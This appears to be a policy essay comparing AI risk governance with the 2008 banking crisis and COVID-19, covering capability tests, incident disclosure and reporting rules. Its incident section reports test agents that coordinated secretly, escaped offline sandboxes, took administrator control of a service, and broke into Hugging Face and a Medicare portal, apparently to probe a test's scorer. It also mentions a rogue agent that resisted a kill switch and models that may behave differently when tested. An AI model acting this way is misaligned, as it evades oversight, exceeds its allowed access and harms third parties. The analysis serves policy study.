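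In Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is a limit to how far the race goes if each firm sees immediately when the other stops. If firms find out slowly enough, both may keep going until disaster, and they certainly will if each has too little trust that the other would ever stop. Better monitoring does not always help, because when trust is moderate, a firm that can quickly see its rival stop may prefer to let the rival stop first. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger ends when development stops, so their analysis does not cover an AI model that thieves have already copied.

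In the calibration in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a monthly limit on risk that only the leading country adopts makes that country's AI safer but raises the risk for the world, because the rival can catch up at a time when both have highly capable systems.

An AI system that acts against its instructions may respond to attempts to stop it. Tom's Hardware mentions a startup that paused testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. People dispute whether such a system has aims as a person does, but the answer makes little difference to an engineer trying to shut it down. Officials can't reassure the system with a guarantee, as they could a bank depositor, or sign an agreement with it, as they could with a rival state. Their best chance is to limit in advance what it can access, because a shutdown plan may rely on computers the system already controls.

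### Rules that the other side can read

Published lending rules calm depositors, but they also let bankers adjust their behaviour. During the pandemic, a government could announce that it would close restaurants when hospitals were 80% full. The virus would not react to the announcement, although people might.

All three kinds of AI opponent might exploit a published rule. A thief who knows how many rented chips will trigger a report can rent slightly fewer from each of several cloud providers. A rival that knows which test result will make the leader pause can prepare to overtake it. A developer that must add safeguards above a certain score may test less thoroughly, or train the model to score just below that threshold. And since AI models learn from text on the internet, a published plan for monitoring them may end up in their training data.

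If a regulator cannot commit to a policy, Koh and Sanguanmoo point out, a company may speed up or hold back today to influence tomorrow's rule. They show that their adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both protects against the worst case and always gives the regulator reason to keep it.

Secrecy about how violations are detected helps more than secrecy about penalties. Suppose a company gains 5 by hiding a worrying test result and pays 50 if an inspector finds it. Random inspections deter the company if they would find the result more than 10% of the time. If the inspector announces the dates in advance, the company can hide the evidence before each visit, and the same number of inspections may not deter it at all.

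Penalties and thresholds mostly have to be public. A company can't obey a limit it doesn't know about, and a rival state won't be deterred by a response it doesn't expect. But a thief could learn as much from Mengesha's proposed registry of planned responses as other companies would. One compromise would be to publish who will act and with what powers, and to show the methods of detection only to the regulator.

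### The irreversible cost of waiting

Delaying AI can also cause irreversible harm, because people who might have been saved by better medicine will die if that medicine arrives later. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Counting only the interests of people alive today, he finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

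Other researchers weigh the risk very differently. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner concerned with social welfare would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even a tiny risk of extinction. Haggstrom, a critic of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom cautions in the paper's online version that he leaves out important factors, including how to minimise the risk of an existential catastrophe.

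The release example can include the victims of delay by increasing the loss from waiting. If that loss is *c* instead of 2, and waiting still reveals whether the model is safe, the expected value of waiting is 0.9 × (10 − *c*). Waiting is better than releasing now if *c* is below about 6.7, or two-thirds of the value of a safe release. A few months of testing would rarely cause a loss that large, but a delay of decades might. Never releasing the model is worth 0, which is worse than releasing it at once.

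The objection is therefore strong against a permanent halt, or a long pause in which nobody learns anything, but weak against a short pause with good tests. Bostrom's conclusion is similar. In many of the cases he models, the best strategy is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). This strategy requires that the developer can keep the system secure during the pause and that no rival is about to release its own.

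*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a scenario with a longer delay, in which a developer spends up to a year on safety research before resuming its normal pace. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. The 75% is a judgement, and many researchers would put it much lower. If the true figure were 1%, the same delay could reduce the risk by less than one percentage point, and the case for it would be much weaker.

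### Acting before being certain

Both crises seem to show that officials should act before they are certain. If cases in an epidemic double every three days, waiting two weeks multiplies them by about 25. COVID-19 restrictions did real damage, but governments could lift them if the virus turned out milder than feared. A bank guarantee cost little if it went unused. In both crises, acting early therefore usually kept more options open than waiting.

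Acting in an AI emergency may mean releasing a model, restricting it or disconnecting it, and only some of these steps can be undone. The lesson to act before being sure therefore applies to reversible steps such as delaying a release, limiting access or warning the owners of vulnerable systems. It doesn't apply to publishing weights, which can't be undone, so the developer should be much surer before doing that.

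A suspected theft of model weights is the clearest case for acting early. If disconnecting the computers that hold the weights does 1 unit of harm and losing the weights does 60, disconnection is worthwhile whenever the chance of a theft in progress is above 1.7%. The rule would still be right even if almost all such alarms were false. But an intruder who knows the rule could set off alarms on purpose until staff tired of responding. The developer would need to vary its checks and limit the disruption enough that staff could disconnect repeatedly, for example by running a separate system for customers.

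Early legislation is harder to get right. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock warn that governments may lock in badly designed rules if they act too early and lose the chance to act at all if they act too late. They propose that governments build the capacity to govern AI now, which commits them to little. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards works better in many situations than restricting them beforehand. Liability makes sense when a company can pay for the harm and a court can trace it, but it is much less useful after a theft by an unknown group.

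Governments can reduce the risk of acting early by making the first measures temporary. An order to hold back a model for 60 days gives testers time to learn more about it before officials have to decide again. An emergency power with no end date may be as hard to revoke as a published model is to withdraw.

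## Capability tests: danger that appears before any loss

An official who orders a developer to hold back a model for 60 days needs a reason to start on that day. In 2008 officials usually acted on a price or a withdrawal, and in 2020 they acted on a count of infected people. If nobody has used a dangerous capability yet, a test result may be the only reason available.

### Warning signals in the two crises

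Bankers in 2007 watched the interbank spread, the gap between the interest rate on three-month loans between banks and the expected rate on overnight loans over the same period. A three-month loan carries more risk that the borrower will fail or that the lender will need the cash, so the gap widens when banks stop trusting one another. For years it had been about 0.1 percentage points. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could not value their mortgage securities, and about a month later the gap was close to 1 point. In October 2008 it passed 3.6 points. Officials could also count withdrawals. In the week of Lehman's bankruptcy, investors took roughly $300 billion out of money-market funds that lent to companies.

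In 2020 health officials relied mainly on counts of cases and deaths, which both lagged behind infections. People who died of COVID-19 typically died about three weeks after catching it. If infections double every three days, they grow 128-fold in that time, so each day's reported deaths reflected a much smaller epidemic than the current one. Sewage gave an earlier signal, because infected people shed the virus even if they don't feel ill or get tested. Dutch researchers found traces of the virus in the sewage of Amersfoort in early March 2020, six days before the city reported its first case.

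Anyone could see the interbank spread without a bank's permission, and no single company could stop sewage samples from revealing an epidemic. But the virus appeared in sewage only after people were infected.

### Simulated attacks and task lengths

A capability evaluation can detect a danger before it causes any loss. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into without human help. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, it completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

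A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It gives a model many short, separate cyber tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and works out the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded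 that trend. METR, a research non-profit, applies the same idea to software tasks, and AISI calculates from METR's results that the task length has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024.

Both measures have an upper limit. The longest of AISI's short tasks takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI could estimate a task length only because it limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), a small number for such work. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate an estimate. METR warned in May that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and it said its June results for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

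The interbank spread had no maximum, so it could register a panic worse than anyone had imagined, but a set of tests has a top score because someone has to write the hardest task in advance. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says that most benchmarks contain tasks of fairly similar difficulty, so scores rise slowly, then very fast, and then stop being informative. Test designers have also tended to underestimate progress.

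### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder cybersecurity range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try that December.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its builders planted no attack route, whereas The Last Ones contained one. A model starts on a machine connected to the network, without a password, and must take control of the research division's computers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, counts 12 successes out of 12 for the newer model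 and 11 out of 11 for the older one, with one further run cut short by a technical fault.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
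| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

The conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security staff were watching the network, and one of Windows' main password protections was off because it did not work in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The network had no cloud services, which most real companies use.

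Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. That seems fair, since many real networks are less well protected than Zero Energy, and a criminal needs to get into only some of them.

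### The Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" cyber level, the highest capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

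The designation concerned what Astra could do and did not require it to have harmed anyone. Other OpenAI agents had broken into a real company's systems during a test in July, but nothing comparable to a falling price or a rising case count changed between 31 August and 1 September. The difference was that OpenAI had reached a judgement about its own product.

Outsiders could check part of that judgement. The security company Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the following success rates:

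| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The table shows a large rise, but the measure is rough. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard ones than on medium ones, so human ideas of difficulty do not match very well what is difficult for a model. The percentages also do not determine whether Astra belonged above the Critical line, and the company that decided this was also the one that would sell the model.

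OpenAI began rolling out Astra two days later, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. So under its framework, a Critical result calls for stronger safeguards but does not by itself block a model's release. This is closer to a bank regulator demanding more capital than to a government closing restaurants.

### A new attack on encryption

The other alarm concerned encryption, which protects data with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind RSA, the method that secures much of the internet, so the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been releasing replacements since 2024. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

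AI models had already begun to find weaknesses in candidates for such standards. HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's Mythos improved the best known attack on it in 60 hours of work. Anthropic reported that the improved attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new quantum method for attacking some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The finding was theoretically surprising but harmless in practice. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported that, according to three researchers who had reviewed the method, the attack would need at least 2^1000 quantum bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

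An attack can be a breakthrough even if it is useless in practice, because cryptographers care how fast the number of steps it takes grows as keys get longer. As an invented example, suppose the old attack on a key of size *n* takes 2^(*n*/8) steps and the new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ *n*)²).

| Key size *n* | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^128 steps | 2^1,000 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^512 steps | 2^1,440 steps |
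| 16,384 | 2^2,048 steps | 2^1,960 steps |

The new attack is far too slow to use at current key sizes and is faster than the existing attack only when keys are 16 times longer. But if later work reduced the 10 in the formula to 1, the new attack would take 2^100 steps at the smallest size and would immediately be the faster one. So a result that is harmless now can still be a reason to prepare.

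The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a body of academic and industry cryptographers, reached a similar view in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The assessment calls the scale of the attack "galactic" but expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and leaves open whether the improvements will ever threaten the real standards. It advises organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old ones with far fewer resources. It also recommends combining methods that depend on different kinds of mathematics, and designing systems so that owners can quickly replace any one method.

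Anthropic gave several of these cryptographers its results on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them. Outsiders, meanwhile, had only rumours. Researchers heard of the finding after a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Nature* ran a speculative story on 26 November, and a CIRG website appeared, listing 21 well-known cryptographers and promising a "forthcoming statement". People who saw the site could reasonably conclude that something terrible had happened.

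Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne said there was little reason to keep a harmless result secret for so long, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says no immediate threat uncovered by encryption flaws*. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, puts more of the blame on commentators who would not wait for the disclosure. Both have a point, but two weeks of expert checking was short for a result of this kind, and the reviewers were also checking that it was harmless. Early denials can also help attackers, because if a company always announces quickly that a finding is harmless, attackers will infer from its silence about the next one that the finding is dangerous.

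That difficulty arose two days later, on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. The NSA named neither the companies nor the algorithms (Sabin 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). In a joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's work. The NSA mentioned several companies, and its guidance left the lattice standards unchanged.

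The owner of a vulnerable system had to decide whether to spend money based on a warning that only a small group could check. In 2007, by contrast, a sceptical banker could at least look at the interbank spread.

Some of the harm may also have happened already. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read once they had the means, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". If so, the victims will find out only when somebody reads their files.

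### What the tests miss

Small numbers of attempts make results noisy. Mythos Preview's score rose from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10, but two equally able models would produce a gap that large by chance more than one time in ten. A model that fails about a fifth of the time could still succeed in 12 out of 12 attempts.

Most errors in these tests probably make models look weaker than they are. AISI found that performance on The Last Ones was still rising when attempts reached their limit of 100 million tokens, and it expects that better supporting software or a human partner would improve the Zero Energy results. A model's abilities can also change without a new release, as they did between the two versions of Mythos Preview. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in use.

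Other errors make the tests overstate danger. AISI acknowledged that its early ranges had no active defenders and that models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Epoch AI reports that sceptics make a related point about GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests. OpenAI released it, and no catastrophe followed. This is evidence that a high score does not lead straight to disaster, though the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards that testers often switch off. A few months without a disaster are also weak evidence about a rare event. Even if a disaster had a 10% chance of happening in a year, three months without one would be likely.

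The lattice finding did not clearly fall under any of the usual capability thresholds, which mostly concern weapons, cyberattacks and automated research. Cryptographers could judge it within two weeks because their field, unlike most other areas of AI risk, already had a common way to measure an attack, by the number of computing steps it takes.

### Risk that builds up in calm years

Financial danger also builds up before anybody loses money, so the contrast with 2008 may seem overdrawn. The economist Hyman Minsky argued that long periods of calm produce crises by encouraging people to borrow more and lenders to ask fewer questions. US mortgage debt almost doubled between 2001 and 2007, but the interbank spread remained tiny until August 2007, so this market signal was most reassuring when the danger was close to its greatest. On this view, a capability test is like measuring debt, and the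 proper comparison is with 2005, not the week Lehman failed.

The objection is good, and regulators have acted on it. The Basel III rules include a capital buffer that banks must build up in good years. Regulators compare a country's total credit, as a share of its economy, with the long-run trend. When credit is more than 2 percentage points above the trend, the guideline is for banks to hold extra capital, which rises linearly to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets when the gap reaches 10 points. Like the extra capital required of the largest banks, this buffer applies before any loss.

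Officials have found the countercyclical capital buffer hard to use. The Bank of England raised its buffer to 1% and could release it when COVID-19 arrived, but US regulators left theirs at zero through the boom of the late 2010s. AI developers have sometimes shown more restraint than bankers or their regulators. Anthropic's chief executive said in early December that the company had postponed training its next leading model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. By then several developers had reported real misbehaviour by models under test, so the company was not acting in a completely calm period.

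A capability test is in some ways a better instrument than a measure of debt, because AISI can attack a copy of a network twelve times and change one condition at a time, while nobody can make a banking system fail in a laboratory. The drawback is that testers need the developer's cooperation to switch off a closed model's safeguards, whereas debt figures come from published accounts that any economist can examine.

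The remaining difference is in what happens between the first warning and the disaster. In the financial crisis, thirteen months passed between the jump in the interbank spread and Lehman's failure, and smaller losses during that time convinced many doubters. Cyber capabilities will probably cause smaller losses first too, because criminals will start by using them on weak targets, so the difference from finance is modest. But a capability to help make a biological weapon may cause no losses between the test result and the first attack, and in that case the difference is almost as large as it first appears.

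### The 2009 stress tests

Officials once used test results to end a panic. In early 2009 investors knew that some large US banks had lost enough money to be in danger, but could not tell which. The Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 largest, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. They estimated that these banks would lose about $600 billion in total over two years if the recession became much worse. On 7 May they published the results for each bank. Nine had enough capital, and the other ten needed about $75 billion more between them. The ten had until November to raise it, and the Treasury had promised to supply capital to any that could not find private investors. Most found them, and the main exception was GMAC, a car lender.

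An example shows why both the publication and the promise mattered. Suppose ten banks each owe $100. Eight have assets worth $110 each and two have assets worth $80 each, but nobody can tell which banks are which. Someone who lends to a bank picked at random has a 20% chance of losing a fifth of the money, an expected loss of 4%. The interest on an overnight loan is too low to cover that, so lenders avoid all ten banks.

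If regulators only publish the results, lenders return to the eight sound banks and abandon the other two, which fail immediately. If the Treasury also gives each weak bank $30, all ten can borrow again, at a total cost of $60. Without the test, the Treasury would have to give $30 to every bank, at a total cost of $300, to be sure of reaching the two weak ones.

In July 2010, European regulators published the results of a bank stress test that had weaker support behind it. Only seven of the 91 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of just €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the country needed an international rescue, mainly because of its banks. Investors learned to distrust the test results.

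Published AI tests could restore confidence in one situation, when people are more afraid than the facts justify. The CIRG assessment did this for encryption. It had no money behind it and needed none, because the experts had no weakness to repair. Readers believed the experts partly because they were independent of Anthropic and partly because they explained what they did not know. A developer's test of its own model would have been less convincing, just as investors in 2009 would have doubted a bank that graded itself.

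Publication alone does much less when the facts are bad. The bank stress tests measured each bank's shortfall in dollars, and dollars from any source could fill it. Nobody knows how to express the gap between Zero Energy and a safe hospital network as a single number, and different weaknesses need different remedies.

For a cyber capability, the closest equivalent to a bank raising capital is repair work by the organisations at risk. They have limited time, since Haigh expects open-weight models to reach Astra's level of cyber capability during 2027. In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), he urges organisations to reassess their risks, and the centre's advice includes fixing flaws within hours and disconnecting old systems that nobody can monitor. The ten American banks also had limited time, about six months, to fill their gaps,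 but regulators checked each one and the Treasury was ready to pay, whereas a hospital that cannot afford the repairs has only the NCSC's advice.

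## Incident records: what developers knew and when outsiders learned

In several capability test runs in 2026 without the usual safeguards, models reached the internet and broke into the computers of real organisations. The damage was small compared with WannaCry. The published dates show how long it took each developer to notice and outsiders to find out.

### Four incidents and their dates

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Each agent (a copy of a model working autonomously on a task) was supposed to work alone and offline. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack seems to have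 been aimed mainly at finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

A month earlier, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had got into non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

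Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. Three different models attacked three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

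Google confirmed in September an incident from May that involved its Gemini model.

| | OpenAI, Hugging Face | OpenAI, Medicare | Anthropic, three organisations | Google, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 18 June | From April | May |
| Developer knew | 20 July | By 12 August | 24 July | – |
| Victim or government told | 20 July | 10 September | 27 July (one not reached) | – |
| Public learned | 21 July | 24 September | 30 July | September |
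| Days from event until developer knew | 9 | 55 | 85–114 | – |
| Days from knowing to notice | 0 | 29 | 3 | – |
| Days from event to notice | 9 | 84 | 88–117 | – |
| Days from event until public learned | 10 | 98 | 91–120 | 93–152 |

Dashes mark unconfirmed dates. Ranges cover events for which only the month is known, and for Anthropic they refer to the earliest incidents. The Australian figure of 84 days, which also appears in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, counts from the California date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. The agent got in early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California, and OpenAI's email arrived on 10 September Australian time. Using Australian dates for both events, the gap was 83 days.

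Most of the delay came before the developer knew that anything was wrong. Anthropic took almost three months or more to discover that it had something to report, then three days to send its notices. It searched 141,006 of its own test runs only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July.

Most victims were no quicker to notice. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and neither had the Australian government. Hugging Face did notice. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and went to the police without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

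### What counts as knowing

The table gives 20 July as the date OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face attack, because that is when the company connected its agents to it. But OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem earlier. OpenAI reports that an internal team observed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission around 26 May, 46 days before the breach. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test that would later produce the attack. On-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

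On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July response did not know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

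OpenAI knew 46 days before the breach, 14 days before, or 9 days after, depending on whose knowledge counts. Any law that sets a deadline based on when a developer learns of an incident has to specify whose knowledge counts.

In another case, OpenAI staff seem to have understood what had happened well before the public did. In early September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had targeted a German wiki, but only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which is narrower than the accusation about executives. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes a statement in which the company said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

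OpenAI published its own disclosure standard on 16 September. It sets a deadline of six business days for incidents that are ready for disclosure and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI promises an initial notice "as soon as possible". The incidents that concern outsiders most therefore have the loosest deadline. Some delay in telling the public is justified, since a notice could direct attackers to a flaw that the victim has not yet repaired, but that risk doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim.

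### An email to a public inbox

In November, Australia's parliament received almost 100 pages of government emails and texts about the Medicare breach. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours later.

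On Monday 14 September, the agency began checking whether the flaw was real. The next day it confirmed the flaw, rated the incident as "low" in impact, told Australia's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident on 19 September. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The public found out on 24 September.

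Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained with good reason about OpenAI's delay. But after the email arrived, the government took nine days to tell him and fourteen to tell the public. A notice is useful only if it reaches someone whose job is to act on it, and on 10 September nobody in Australia had the job of acting on notices about AI incidents.

### What self-reported cases cannot show

Anthropic found six problem runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That figure covers only one company's cyber tests and the cases its reviewers recognised, so it is not a general rate of break-ins by AI agents. A developer that has never searched its records will report no incidents, so ranking companies by reported incidents would make those that search least look safest. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, similarly argues that the first two disclosures, which came nine days apart,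 do not establish an industry pattern.

Developers also describe the cause of their own incidents, and they have a stake in how it is described. Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment. This argument has some support, since Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation. But Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic made the same argument in a letter to Congress and later walked it back.

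Outside investigation helps, but it has limits. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and read or sampled about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI chose the period they could study, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says it removed nothing important without a note. The transcripts were so long that METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. METR did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and could not check it.

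METR knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators next time. It says this affected some judgement calls about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. Any investigator who needs an invitation has the same problem. METR now wants independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

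### Bank examiners and Repo 105

US federal law lets examiners inspect all the affairs of a national bank without its consent and question its officers under oath. The largest banks have examiners on site all year. Banks pay for this through compulsory fees, but they cannot set the scope, choose the examiner or edit the findings. The findings go to an agency that can order changes, and the public does not normally see them.

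Inspectors can still miss a lot, as they did at Lehman Brothers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised the firm under a voluntary programme. After Bear Stearns collapsed in March 2008, the SEC and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York both placed staff inside Lehman. Lehman made its heaviest use of an accounting device called Repo 105 during those months.

In an ordinary repo, a firm sells bonds for cash and promises to buy them back a few days later. This is really a loan, so the bonds stay on the firm's balance sheet. Lehman handed over bonds worth at least 105% of the cash it received, and claimed that the extra 5% allowed it to record the deal as a sale. Just before the end of a quarter, it used the cash to pay off other debts. A few days into the next quarter, it borrowed again to buy the bonds back.

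A firm with $20 of its own capital and $300 of assets has a leverage ratio of 15. If it moves $50 of bonds off its books and repays $50 of debt, its assets fall to $250 and the ratio to 12.5. The firm is no safer, because the bonds will be back within days. Lehman did this with about $50 billion at the end of May 2008, which let it report a net leverage ratio of 12.1 instead of 13.9.

Anton Valukas, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, reported in 2010 that Lehman had not told the government, its investors or its own board how it recorded its repos. The government officials stationed at Lehman were mainly watching whether it had enough cash to survive a run, so they had little reason to ask. Matthew Lee, a senior vice president, raised concerns about the accounts in a letter to managers in May 2008 and told the firm's auditors about the repos in June. He lost his job soon after writing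 the letter.

Repo 105 kept lenders and regulators from seeing how exposed Lehman was. Discovering it might not have saved the firm, because it did not cause Lehman's losses, which came mostly from property. The SEC closed the voluntary programme that September, and its chairman, Christopher Cox, said the crisis had shown that voluntary regulation does not work.

Inspectors can also find the right problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings from the Federal Reserve, about three times as many as similar banks.

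### The 24-hour rule and Wuhan

Under the International Health Regulations, a state must assess an urgent health event within 48 hours of learning of it. If the event may amount to an international emergency, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Officials ask whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it could lead to limits on travel or trade. The state must notify if at least two answers are yes, even if the disease is unidentified and regardless of how many people have died.

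Doctors in Wuhan were reporting unusual pneumonia cases to local health officials by 27 December 2019. The city's health commission sent hospitals an internal notice on 30 December, which leaked, and issued a public notice the next day. The WHO's office in China learned of the outbreak by reading the public notice online. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January, and China replied on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations call for an initial reply within 24 hours. That day, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January.

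The rule has no penalty for breaking it, which may have mattered. A larger weakness was that the duty to notify falls on the national government, whose deadline starts only when local officials report the news to it, and those officials had reasons not to. The most effective part was the WHO's power to act on unofficial sources and then demand an explanation.

The wiki case was similar, except that journalists noticed the problem rather than WHO staff reading a website. The Hugging Face investigation moved quickly once the victim had published what it knew.

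### Reporting duties for AI developers

Three sets of rules now oblige developers to report incidents, or soon will.

| Rule | Applies | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | "Within 15 days of discovering" a critical safety incident; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | "Seventy-two hours" |
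| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2025 | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | For developers that sign | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

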